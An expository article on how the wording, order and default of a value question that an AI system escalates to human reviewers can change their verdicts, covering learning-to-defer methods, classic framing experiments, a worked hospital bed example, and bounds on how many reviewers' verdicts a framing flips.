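# Testing Whether Framing Decides Human Verdicts on Value Questions Escalated by AI

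## What is an escalated value question, and how can its wording change the answer?

Many AI systems, such as software that reads X-rays or filters photographs, decide the cases they can handle and pass the rest to a person. Handing a choice to a person in this way is an *escalation*, and the person's answer is the *verdict*. Most research on escalation concerns questions of fact, where someone can later check whether the person was right. A *value question* is about what matters or what ought to be done, and it has no agreed answer to check the verdict against. For example, whether a hospital should move one patient out of intensive care to make room for another depends on what the hospital owes to each of them, even if the doctors agree on every medical detail.

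A person's answer to a value question can depend on how the question is presented. This matters for escalation because a system must use some wording and some order when it hands over a choice, and those may influence the verdict.

### How a system comes to hand over a choice

The older method is *selective prediction*, in which the system scores its confidence in each answer and abstains when the score is below a threshold. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between making errors and refusing to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for an abstention, the system should answer only when it is at least 80 per cent confident. The rule is the same no matter who or what handles the remaining cases. Doku's examples of a fallback include a plain popularity ranking as well as manual review.

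That is a weakness when a human does pick them up. Suppose a program that detects melanoma is poor at recognising the unpigmented kind. Selective prediction sends those cases to the doctor, but the doctor may be even worse at them, and then the program should have answered after all. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, used this example to argue for a method they named *learning to defer*. Their paper, which came out at the NeurIPS conference in 2018, gives the system a third option besides yes and no, called PASS, and trains it on the performance of human and machine together. The loss for each case is

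(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (human's loss),

where s is 1 if the system passes and 0 if it answers. Selective prediction with a fixed penalty for abstaining is the special case in which the human's loss is the same on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method a firmer theoretical footing. Their system combines a classifier, which predicts the answer, with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should respond. The ideal rejector defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. If that guess has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the case goes to a doctor who gets such cases right 80 per cent of the time, but stays with the classifier if the doctor is right only 60 per cent of the time. Minimising the team's error rate directly is computationally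 hard, so they constructed a substitute loss that, in theory, leads to the same decisions. Training on it requires a sample of past cases with the expert's answer and the correct answer for each.

Researchers have since extended learning to defer to cover several experts and several tasks at once. They have also begun to doubt one of its assumptions, that people answer a deferred case as they would have answered it otherwise. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. One group received an even mix. Another received nine smooth galaxies for every non-smooth one, an imbalance like those that deferral methods produce when one class was rare in their training data. The images came from the same pool, but the first group classified 72 per cent of smooth galaxies correctly and the second 62 per cent.

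Telling people that an AI has handed a question to them can also change their answers. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) had 198 people look for animals in wildlife photographs that an AI model was too uncertain to classify. Participants were right 58.4 per cent of the time with no message about the AI, and 61.9 per cent of the time when told that the AI had deferred, perhaps because they assumed the photograph was hard and looked more closely.

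Clinicians did worse when shown the same sort of note. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. For some of the clinicians, the AI withheld its unreliable predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians failed to treat 42 per cent of the conditions that needed treatment, against 31 per cent when no AI was involved. They had all ticked a box confirming that the AI was not giving an opinion when it withheld a prediction. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or practice may account for part of the difference.

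### Why a value question has no error rate

All three experiments depend on an answer key. In the respiratory study, physicians had diagnosed each patient by reviewing their charts. Volunteers had labelled the galaxies and the wildlife photographs, and the researchers treated the majority or consensus label as correct. The researchers could therefore tell whether a change in people's answers made them more or less accurate. This allowed Bondi and colleagues to recommend their message, and Jabbour and colleagues to warn against relying on theirs.

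Without an answer key, wording can still change the answers, but nobody can call the change better or worse. If one wording of the intensive-care question makes reviewers more willing to move the patient, no chart review will show that they have become more accurate. Mozannar and Sontag's deferral rule has the same problem. It compares the machine's chance of matching the correct answer with the expert's, and on a value question neither chance has a meaning until somebody supplies a substitute for "correct".

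A majority vote is an imperfect substitute because it records answers to a question asked in a particular form. The deferral literature already uses votes as labels, sometimes for judgments fairly close to value questions. One of the data sets that Pesenti and colleagues used consists of tweets that annotators had sorted into hate speech, merely offensive language, or neither. Relying on votes is tolerable for classifying galaxies, because each galaxy has a shape that the voters are trying to report. There is no comparable fact to report in a vote on who should have a hospital bed, so if the form of the question changes people's votes, it also changes the label.

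*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes the same problem for human choices in general. If one mountain peak looks taller than another from one place and shorter from somewhere else, a traveller concludes that one of the impressions must be wrong, and in principle a survey could settle which. Choices have no equivalent of a mountain's true height, so we can only test whether they are consistent, by asking the same question in two ways and checking whether the answers agree.

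### The disease problem

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example of that test, students were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people. Each student chose between two programmes to combat it. One group read the results described as lives saved, and a separate group read them described as deaths.

| | Lives saved (152 people) | Deaths (155 people) |
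|---|---|---|
| Certain result | 200 saved: chosen by 72% | 400 die: chosen by 22% |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that none do: chosen by 28% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: chosen by 78% |

The rows describe the same programmes, because if 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die. Yet a clear majority chose the certain result in one row and only a clear minority did in the other. A *version* of a question is one way of posing it, with a particular wording, order and default. A *framing effect* is the difference between two versions in the share of people who give a particular answer, here 50 percentage points.

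Their explanation is that people judge results as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each additional life saved or lost affects them less than the one before. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 seems worth less than saving 200 for certain. Similarly, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so people choose to gamble because a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths seems less terrible than 400 deaths for certain.

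Neither choice is a mistake in itself. Gaines (2025) points out in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* that disliking risk is a taste, not an error. But switching between the choices when only the wording changes violates what Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, calls description invariance, the principle that preferences should not depend on which of two descriptions of the same thing a person reads.

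The 50-point gap is larger than later researchers have usually found. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the disease problem and a dozen other classic findings in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. The effect held up, but Gaines puts its size at 53 to 67 per cent of the original. His own version, which he put to 1,000 Americans in 2020 as a choice about reopening after COVID restrictions, produced a gap of about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most other replications from that year found clear effects, though none as large as the first. The disease problem is good evidence that wording can change a choice about lives, but it is a poor guide to how much wording will change other choices.

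Expertise and confidence do not seem to protect people much from framing effects. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, reported that inconsistent answers across framings were as common among sophisticated respondents as among naive ones, even when the same people answered both versions within a few minutes. They concluded that people who feel sure of a choice may still choose differently when it is framed another way. They recommended framing a decision in more than one way to see whether the preference stays the same, and every test of framing on escalated questions uses this basic procedure.

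### Wording, order and default

A system that escalates a question has three levers on the answer, whether or not its designers mean to pull them.

*Wording* means the terms used to describe the options in a question. Two versions of a question may describe outcomes as lives saved or as deaths, or they may differ only in a verb. In a 1941 survey experiment by Rugg, recounted by Klein and colleagues, 62 per cent of respondents said no when asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent said yes when asked whether it should forbid them.

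*Order* covers both the sequence within a question and what comes before it. A survey that Hyman and Sheatsley published in 1950 asked Americans whether communist reporters should be free to work in the United States. Support was higher among people who had just been asked whether American reporters should be free to work in communist countries, presumably because they felt bound to grant the same freedom they had just demanded. A reviewer working through a queue of escalations also sees each case after earlier ones, and the galaxy experiment suggests that the mix of cases in the queue can affect the answers.

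The *default* is the option that takes effect if the human does nothing, or that the screen shows as already selected. People tend to stay with it. Defaults make the results harder to interpret, because a reviewer who agrees with the default may leave the same record as one who never looked at the case.

In an invented example, a hospital's AI system has to recommend whether to move patient A out of intensive care to make room for patient B. It cannot tell which option people would value more, so it escalates the question to human reviewers. One hundred reviewers are asked whether to "give B the bed", and 62 say yes. Another hundred are asked whether to "take the bed from A", and 44 say yes. In both groups, a yes means that A leaves and B moves in, though a critic might still deny that the two wordings are equivalent. The system could also have varied the order, by describing B's condition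 before A's, or the default, by keeping A in place unless a reviewer objected within ten minutes.

The framing effect in the example is 18 percentage points. It also changes the *outcome*, the decision the hospital reaches by combining the verdicts. Under majority rule, B gets the bed in the first version and A keeps it in the second. If the hospital treated the majority view as the correct answer, as the deferral literature does with galaxies, it would have two correct answers that contradict each other.

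### The answer nobody sees

Suppose one of the first hundred reviewers is a nurse who read "give B the bed" and said yes. To find out whether the framing decided her verdict, we would have to know whether she would have answered differently if she had read another version. Everything else would have to stay the same, including the patients, the facts on the screen and her mood that morning.

The nurse answered only one version of the question, so nobody can directly observe whether the other wording would have changed her answer. The hospital could show her the second version an hour later, but by then she will have thought about the case and may want to be consistent. Introspection is not much help either. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people are normally unaware of the other frames they might have met and of how those frames would have affected their preferences. They also held that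 the frame a person adopts depends partly on the formulation and partly on the person's own norms and habits, so a wording that sways the nurse may not sway her colleague.

The hospital can assign reviewers to versions at random. The two groups are then alike on average, so the 44 yeses in the second group give an estimate of how the first group would have answered the second version. Tversky and Kahneman did this with their two groups of students, and the effect appeared without any student having to contradict themselves. The comparison shows that wording changed the total, but it does not identify the reviewers who would have switched or, without further assumptions, even how many there are. A hospital that escalates the case only once, to one reviewer in one version, has no second group to compare, so it cannot tell from its records whether the wording decided who got the bed.

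## When do two versions ask the same question?

The gap between the hospital's two groups of reviewers is a framing effect only if "give B the bed" and "take the bed from A" are the same question. If one wording conveyed information that the other left out, the reviewers had good reason to answer differently. Two versions can match in the outcomes they describe, the morally relevant features of the case, or the information readers can draw from them, and they may match in one respect but differ in another.

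### Same outcomes

Most framing research uses pairs of descriptions that are logically equivalent, so if either is true, the other must be too. For example, a treatment that 85 per cent of patients survive is one that 15 per cent do not. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* calls such pairs equivalence frames and contrasts them with emphasis frames, which draw attention to different facts. If one version mentioned only B's young children and another only A's, a gap in the verdicts would show how much reviewers care about children, not that the wording had swayed them.

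Even the disease problem may fall short of this standard. Kühberger points out that the option of saving 200 people for certain does not mention the other 400, while the gamble states both possible results. According to *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025), the framing effect vanished when he added, in a 1995 experiment, that 400 people would not be saved under the certain option. Others have suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because similar effects occur with bets on money, where it would be strange to read a stated sum as a minimum.

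The hospital's wordings have the same kind of gap. "Give B the bed" leaves out where A goes, so a reviewer might imagine that A has another bed waiting. "Take the bed from A" leaves out who gets it. Reviewers may therefore have pictured different transfers. This can be fixed by stating in both versions the whole exchange and what happens to each patient if the reviewer says no, so that only the verb differs.

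### Same morally relevant features

Two cases can have the same outcome and still pose different moral questions. In one standard case, Abigail can push a button that diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In another, her button moves a bystander into the trolley's path, and his body stops it. Five people live and one dies in both cases, but many people see a moral difference between redirecting a danger and using a person's body to stop it.

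If patient A already occupies the bed, the reviewer must decide whether to withdraw treatment, whereas if both patients are waiting outside, she must decide whom to admit. A reviewer who thinks that a hospital owes more to patients it has begun to treat can answer the two versions differently without contradicting herself. The "give" and "take" wordings come closer to being the same question, because A is in the bed and loses it under both, and the verb only makes one side of the exchange more prominent.

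People also disagree about which features are morally relevant, so logic cannot settle that question, but researchers can ask people what they think. Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, asked participants whether particular facts counted for or against an act, rather than whether the act was permissible. For example, one statement was that the death of a bystander counts against pushing the button. Replacing Abigail with "you" made no detectable difference to the answers in two experiments, with 199 and 204 people.

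The answers were noisy, however. About a quarter of the first group did not agree that causing a death counted against the act. In the second experiment, where everyone judged two trolley cases, 17 to 20 per cent accepted a given consideration in one case but not the other. Ratings like these can show whether two versions differ on average, but one rater's opinion is weak evidence of a difference.

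### Options and the conditions of choice

In economics, *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) draws the line more generally. It describes a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an *ancillary condition*. An ancillary condition is a feature of the setting that may affect what people choose, but that somebody choosing on their behalf would not treat as relevant. The paper's examples include the time of the choice, how the options are presented, and the salience of a default. In these terms, a reframing test holds X fixed and varies d.

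A critic could always move the wording from d into X. "The bed given to B" and "the bed taken from A" would then be two different options, and a person could consistently prefer one and reject the other. Bernheim and Rangel answer that if we build every detail of the situation into the options, each option will occur in only one situation, and we could not use people's choices to infer what they would want in any other.

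They suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A car's colour belongs to the option, because a red car stays red whoever picks it, but the moment at which a person chooses belongs to the act of choosing, and its meaning changes if a planner chooses instead. The verb on the reviewer's screen is ancillary by this test, since neither patient will experience it. A's three days in the bed are not, because the move will be hard on A whoever orders it.

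Bernheim and Rangel admit that some cases are less clear and that analysts may draw the line in different places. They claim only that their method works wherever analysts draw it and shows where a disagreement comes from. This gives the hospital a reason to write down which features it treats as ancillary before it collects any verdicts, so that critics can dispute the list directly.

### What a wording gives away

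The main challenge to framing tests is that a wording can convey more than its literal content. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that logically equivalent wordings can tell a listener different things, because speakers do not choose between them at random. A measuring cup with water up to the middle is both half full and half empty, but people are more likely to call it half empty if it was full before. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess that someone has poured water out.

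Their later chapter, *Framing effects and rationality*, puts the argument in terms of probability. Let C be some background fact that matters to the choice. If writers are more likely to use "give" when C is true,

P("give" | C) > P("give" | not C),

then by Bayes' rule a reader should think C more likely after reading "give" than after reading "take":

P(C | "give") > P(C | "take").

Suppose half of the staff who write the hospital's questions think B has the stronger claim. They write "give" 70 per cent of the time, and the rest write it 40 per cent of the time. The chance that the writer favours B is then 64 per cent if the question says "give" and 33 per cent if it says "take". A reviewer who respects her colleagues' opinions therefore has a reason to answer the two versions differently.

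Speakers do seem to behave in this way. In an earlier study by other researchers, people awarded a research team a larger budget when told that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when told that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie reversed the experiment by describing either a very impressive or a very unimpressive team and asking participants to report its record to a manager. Participants were more likely to report the number of successes when the team was impressive, so a reader who takes "30 successes" as praise is responding to real information.

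On this view, a *flip* (a verdict that differs between two versions) is not necessarily irrational. Sher and McKenzie therefore revise the principle of description invariance to require the same decision only when the descriptions are equivalent in information, so that the reader can learn nothing relevant from the choice of words.

Wording that a computer picks at random carries no hint, but the reviewer may not know it was random, or may read the sentence as she would read one from a colleague. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested how far people adjust for the way wording was chosen in six experiments with 1,211 participants. The framing effect weakened consistently when the speaker was a competitor, whose hints were not to be trusted, but only occasionally when the speaker seemed less free to choose the wording. So the hospital should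 tell reviewers that it assigned the wording at random, but this may not stop them from drawing inferences from it.

The leakage argument also fits some framing effects better than others. The disease problem describes both programmes by lives saved or both by deaths, and it is unclear why either wording would hint that one programme is better. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown that it does. "Give" and "take" seem more likely to carry such a hint, because each emphasises a different patient's interest.

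The kind of information the wording implies also matters. If "take" suggests to reviewers that A still needs the bed, they are guessing at a medical fact, and the hospital can prevent this by stating A's condition. The problem is harder if the wording suggests what its writer thinks the hospital should do. A reviewer may reasonably give that opinion some weight, but the hospital asked for her judgment, and her verdict now partly reflects the hospital's own. A flip between versions then doesn't count against her, though it still means that the wording influenced her verdict.

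### Flips that people stand by

A reviewer may also change her verdict with the wording, without learning anything from it, because her values do not rank the options. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the ban on framing effects assumes complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, a person must prefer one or find them exactly equal. Real values are often vaguer. Someone might value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which buying it and keeping the money are equally good. Values can also conflict, as when Sartre's student was torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. If neither option is better by a person's own values, she makes no error by choosing one under the first wording and the other under the second.

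If this view is right, a reviewer who finds the two patients' claims exactly equal should choose B under either wording once B's odds improve slightly. A reviewer who has no ranking may still change her choice with the wording, because a small improvement does not settle a comparison that her values leave open. Adding a version with slightly better odds for B would help to distinguish these reviewers, as long as the hospital treats it as a change to the options and not as another framing.

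Bermúdez goes further in *Rational Framing Effects* (2022), arguing that a person can rationally value one outcome in two ways while knowing that it is one outcome. His example is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter to get his fleet to Troy. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. Yet following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls these preferences *quasi-cyclical* rather than cyclical because he holds that people choose between outcomes as framed, not between bare outcomes. He argues that different frames bring out different reasons, and that a person facing a complicated decision ought to be sensitive to all of them.

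One objection is that Agamemnon is stuck, and that reason requires him to settle on one description. Bermúdez replies that preferences formed by taking every reason seriously inherit the rationality of that process. Even if Bermúdez is right, Agamemnon still has to sail or stay, and the hospital still has to put someone in the bed. McKenzie and colleagues, who are sympathetic to his view, say that the theory of rational choice under unresolved conflict is far from settled, and that showing any particular framing effect to be of this kind would take much work.

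Bermúdez does not defend the classic laboratory effects, because he thinks people in those experiments usually fail to notice that the descriptions are equivalent and back down when someone points it out. His defence would apply to the nurse only if she had seen both wordings, understood that they described the same transfer, and still judged them differently. A difference between two groups who each read only one wording cannot show that anyone did this.

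Kahneman proposed letting the chooser decide, after considering both versions, whether the differences between them justify different choices. It is less certain than he suggests that people who compare the versions will retreat from inconsistent answers. He and Tversky reported that their respondents wanted to be consistent, but published no figures. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Frisch of people who had answered the disease problem inconsistently. In one experiment, 69 per cent of them agreed that the two versions should be treated alike, but in another only 47 per cent did.

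In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, about 20 per cent of participants switched answers between the versions. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), those who switched rated answering differently at 1.3, while the others rated it at 0.1. Reading arguments on both sides changed these ratings very little. The figures cover only the 53 per cent of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments, but they suggest that a fair number of people will still consider it reasonable to have switched when they see that they did.

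### Order effects and learning

An earlier case can change a later verdict by teaching the reviewer something. *Ordering Effects, Updating Effects, and the Specter of Global Skepticism* (Horne and Livengood, 2017) therefore divides order effects into two kinds. In a *genuine ordering effect*, people have all seen the same material when they answer, and the sequence alone makes a difference. In an *updating effect*, people answer along the way, so those who have already seen another case know or have considered more than those who have not. An updating effect is not by itself a reason to think a judgment unreliable.

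Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, found that judging one case can change how much people agree with a moral principle. Some participants judged whether a surgeon may kill one patient and use the organs to save five, which most people reject. Afterwards they agreed less than a control group with the principle that one should always do whatever saves the most lives. The difference was still there about six hours later, when a passing mood would probably have faded, although only 67 of the 195 participants came back. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* formally models a similar process, in which each question is a small experiment that leads respondents to reflect on their own beliefs.

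In the hospital example, if every reviewer reads about both patients before answering and only the order of the descriptions varies, a gap between the groups' verdicts is a genuine ordering effect. If reviewers judge another bed dispute first, a gap may reflect what they learned from it. To check, the hospital could ask for verdicts on both disputes again at the end, when everyone has seen both. Learning would tend to bring the groups' verdicts closer together, though they could stay apart if reviewers want to stick to their earlier answers.

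Even a real ordering effect can be reasonable when the order is itself evidence. A child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl learns something different from a child who sees the scowl first. Horne and Livengood also warn that distrusting every order-sensitive judgment would mean distrusting memory, testimony and perception as well as moral intuition. But when a random draw sets the order of two paragraphs in a case file, that order is not evidence about the patients.

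### Defaults and the reversal test

People may favour a default for its merits or because it is already in place. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to find out which. They would ask someone who thinks increasing some quantity would be bad whether reducing it would be good. A person who rejects both changes should explain why the present level is best. Without an explanation, we have reason to suspect *status quo bias*, an unjustified preference for things as they are.

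Suppose the hospital reviews every intensive-care stay after five days, and a doctor opposes both an earlier and a later review. The doctor could explain this by saying that staff have planned their shifts around the current timing, since a change would disrupt them, but not by saying only that this is when the hospital does the review.

Bostrom and Ord add a *double reversal test* for people who appeal to such drawbacks. In their example, a pollutant is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe treatment would cancel the loss. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the pollutant disappears, so everyone will become cleverer than before unless they undo the treatment. Someone who would not undo it has trouble explaining why raising intelligence would have been bad in the first place.

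A reversed hospital case would put B in the bed and ask whether to move A in. A reviewer who leaves the bed alone both times favours whoever is already there, either from bias or from a principle about patients under treatment. The reversal helps to find out which, but it asks a different question from the original because it changes who has the bed, which matters to both patients. A test of the default alone would keep A in the bed in both versions and change only which answer is preselected on the screen.

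A preselected answer can also give reviewers information. Designers more often preselect the option they think is right, so a reviewer may follow the selection because she trusts it as a recommendation or as the AI system's best guess. The hospital can use a version with nothing selected for comparison. Asking reviewers afterwards what they thought the selection meant helps to distinguish trust from inattention.

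### Building and checking the versions

The first step is to list the facts that every version must contain. For the hospital, these include each patient's diagnosis, their chances with and without intensive care, how long A has been there, where A would go, and what would result from a yes or a no. Anything that appears in some versions but not others counts as a new fact until someone shows otherwise.

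Each version should then change only one thing from the base. Changing the wording, the order and the default separately gives four versions, including the base, and any gap from the base has a single source. Testing every combination would take eight. The smaller design misses effects that appear only when changes combine, and these do occur. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) had 740 people judge 15 cases using the word "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Overall, the adjective shifted ratings only slightly. But when the side-track trolley case came first, people given the word "blameworthy" no longer distinguished clearly between the three trolley cases, while people given "morally blameworthy" still did. O'Hara and colleagues advise against treating wrongness and blame as interchangeable, so the moral term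 in the question should stay fixed unless it is what is being tested.

People who neither wrote the versions nor will give verdicts should check that they are equivalent. To check the outcomes, they can write down what a yes would do to each patient under each version and compare the answers. To check the moral features, they can rate what counts for and against the transfer, as Andow's participants did. To check for leakage, the hospital can use Sher and McKenzie's reversed experiment, telling some raters that the writer favours B and others that the writer favours A, then asking which wording the writer would use. If the two groups choose differently, the wording reveals the writer's opinion.

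The hospital should not require everyone to agree that two versions are equivalent, since many people deny that even the two disease problems should be treated alike. It should also choose its versions before it sees any verdicts. Otherwise it could discard every wording that changed people's verdicts as "not equivalent" and conclude that framing has no effect.

Reviewers need a comprehension test too, such as asking where A will sleep tonight if the answer is yes. Dropping everyone who fails it is risky because, if one version is harder to understand, that group will lose more people and the two groups will no longer be alike. It is safer to report results both for everyone and for only those who passed.

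Finally, the set should include one version written by someone who favours A and one by someone who favours B. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) review the psychology of framing and describe it as an unavoidable part of human communication, which suggests that no one can write a perfectly neutral version. Advocates will find loaded phrasings that a careful writer trying to be neutral would miss. They must keep to the list of facts, or their versions become emphasis frames. Even then, their wording is likely to reveal their opinions. The hospital should therefore report these versions separately from the base comparison, as a test of how far a verdict withstands a partisan presentation.

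### Paraphrases written by AI

A language model can write dozens of versions in the time a person takes to write one, so it is practical to test more than one pair. But the model can also change the question. A paraphrase might turn "A may deteriorate" into "A will deteriorate", drop the sentence about where A goes, or replace a 20 per cent chance of death with a 20 per cent chance of survival. Comparing every version with the list of facts will catch these errors.

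Changes in tone are harder to catch. The model might change "Take the bed from A" to "reallocate A's bed", which keeps the facts but removes the contrast that the test was meant to study. If it rewrites every version in the same administrative prose, reviewers will give similar verdicts and the question will look more stable than it is. The model can also make the question look less stable than it is by adding a phrase such as "to save B's life" to one version, which gives reviewers a reason that the other versions lack.

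Human raters are still needed even if a second model checks the versions. Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, note that earlier work found signs of framing effects in language models. A model that responds to a loaded word may not recognise it as loaded, and two models trained on similar text may overlook the same word. Models can reasonably draft the versions and compare the facts, but people should judge whether the versions ask the same moral question, because people will give the verdicts.

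## How many verdicts did the framing cause?

Suppose the hospital's two wordings pass these checks. Let p1 be the share of reviewers who say yes to "give B the bed" (62 per cent) and p2 the share who say yes to "take the bed from A" (44 per cent). The framing effect, p1 − p2, is 18 points. With only 100 reviewers in each randomly assigned group, chance could account for part of this effect, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 32 points.

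The hospital wants to know the *flip share*, the share of people whose verdict would differ between the two versions. It may be far higher than the net difference of 18 verdicts in every 100, because "Give" could turn some reviewers from no to yes and others from yes to no, and these changes would cancel out in the totals.

### Opposite flips cancel

Each reviewer belongs to one of four types, depending on how she would answer each wording. *Individual Treatment Effect* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025) uses the same classification for medical trials, where some patients would recover with or without the treatment, some would not recover either way, some would recover only with it, and some only without it. Let *a* be the number of reviewers in every 100 who would say yes to both wordings. The numbers of the other three types then follow from the totals.

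| | Yes to "take" | No to "take" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to "give" | a | 62 − a | 62 |
| No to "give" | 44 − a | a − 6 | 38 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The experiment supplies the totals but not *a*. Since no cell can be negative, *a* must lie between 6 and 44. The reviewers who would flip are in the top right and bottom left cells, and they number (62 − a) + (44 − a) = 106 − 2a. That is 18 if *a* is 44, and 94 if *a* is 6. For any two versions,

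|p1 − p2| ≤ flip share ≤ min(p1 + p2, 2 − p1 − p2).

At the upper end, 56 reviewers in 100 would say yes only to "give", 38 would say yes only to "take", and 6 would give the same answer to both. That is hard to believe, but data from two separate groups of reviewers cannot rule it out. If reviewers' answers to the two wordings were independent, the flip share would be 51 per cent.

Recruiting more reviewers would measure p1 and p2 more precisely, but the range would stay about as wide. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives an extreme example. If a website's click rate is 50 per cent under both the old and new designs, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the users start clicking and the other half stop. The range can also be wide in real data. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) applied bounds of this kind to one measure of how borrowers fared,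 and found that between 28 and 96 per cent benefited.

The effect on one person is even harder to predict. Zhang and Richardson show that if the recovery rates with and without a treatment both lie between 5 and 95 per cent, a prediction about a single patient that must be right 95 per cent of the time cannot rule out benefit, harm or no effect. The hospital's 62 and 44 per cent are well inside those limits, so however many reviewers it recruits, it could not say with 95 per cent confidence whether the framing would change a particular reviewer's verdict, or in which direction.

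The range shrinks to one number if "give" never turns a yes into a no. Economists call this *one-direction assumption*, that a version moves verdicts only one way, frame monotonicity. Nobody would then say yes to "take" but no to "give", so *a* would be 44 and the flip share would be 18 per cent, apart from sampling error.

### Demaree-Cotton's estimate for moral judgments

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, proposed treating the gap between frames as the flip share. In her example, 90 per cent of people call an act right under one frame and 20 per cent do under another. She infers that 70 in every 100 people would have given the opposite judgment under the other frame, and that 30 would have given the same one.

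She then applied the method to published experiments. In one, by Haidt and Baron, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Participants rated the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88 per cent rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66 per cent when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton concludes that there was a 22 per cent chance that the order had determined a given participant's judgment.

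Her table covers 30 such effects from seven studies, mostly order effects. The share of people who would have judged the same way under the other frame ranges from 60 to 96 per cent, with a mean of 79.8. She used this mean in an argument about whether moral intuitions are justified, but the remaining 20.2 per cent is also an estimate of how often framing decides a moral judgment.

This estimate depends on the one-direction assumption. Demaree-Cotton relies on the assumption without naming it when she remarks that people who answered against the frame would not be expected to change their answer under the other one. Without it, subtraction gives only the smallest possible flip share. The flip share could be 70 to 90 per cent in her illustration, and 22 to 46 per cent in the figures from Haidt and Baron. Applying the bounds to each of her 30 effects puts the average share of people who would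 have judged the same way under both frames between 31 and 80 per cent, so her figure of 80 per cent is the most reassuring one the data permit.

The choice of studies, by contrast, lowers the average. Demaree-Cotton averaged only the comparisons that had produced a framing effect and left out 12 in her table that had not. Including those 12 at their observed gaps raises the mean to about 84 per cent. Three of the four lowest figures also come from one study with only 25 people in each order, where large gaps can easily arise by chance.

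### Does a version push only one way?

The one-direction assumption is most plausible for defaults. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, used it to build a method for inferring what people want when framing affects their choices. The working-paper version (Goldin and Reck, 2018) describes a model in which people either consider both options or accept the default. In that model, preselecting an option attracts the people who accept defaults and puts nobody off, so all flips go toward that option.

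The effect of wording is less predictable. A suspicious reviewer might take "give B the bed" for a sales pitch and say no because of it. In one study in Demaree-Cotton's table, a single change of wording moved two groups in opposite directions. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich asked whether a person was morally obliged to shoot one man to save several others. When the person was "Jim" instead of "you", the share who said yes rose from 19 to 53 per cent among non-philosophers but fell from 36 to 9 per cent among philosophers. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the overall share would have risen by less than 4 points, although at least 30 per cent of people would have answered differently. Demaree-Cotton doubts that the two versions are the same question, because readers know things about themselves that they do not know about Jim. Even so, a hospital with results like these would miss nearly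 all of the changed answers if it looked only at the overall share.

Dividing the reviewers into groups can narrow the bounds. Kallus proved that the tightest possible bounds come from calculating them separately for people with the same recorded characteristics and then averaging. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, had earlier narrowed the bounds on related quantities in a similar way. Suppose half of the hospital's reviewers in each version are nurses and half are doctors. The same totals of 62 and 44 per cent could then come from very different rates among nurses and doctors.

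| | Yes to "give" | Yes to "take" | Flip share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: nurses | 94% | 78% | 16–28% |
| Case 1: doctors | 30% | 10% | 20–40% |
| Case 1: everyone | 62% | 44% | 18–34% |
| Case 2: nurses | 80% | 30% | 50–90% |
| Case 2: doctors | 44% | 58% | 14–98% |
| Case 2: everyone | 62% | 44% | 32–94% |

In the first case, most nurses say yes and most doctors say no whatever the wording. This limits how many hidden flips there could be, and lowers the upper bound from 94 to 34 per cent without any assumption about direction. In the second case, the word "give" makes nurses more willing to move the patient and doctors less willing. If that pattern is real, the one-direction assumption is false, and at least 32 per cent of reviewers would flip.

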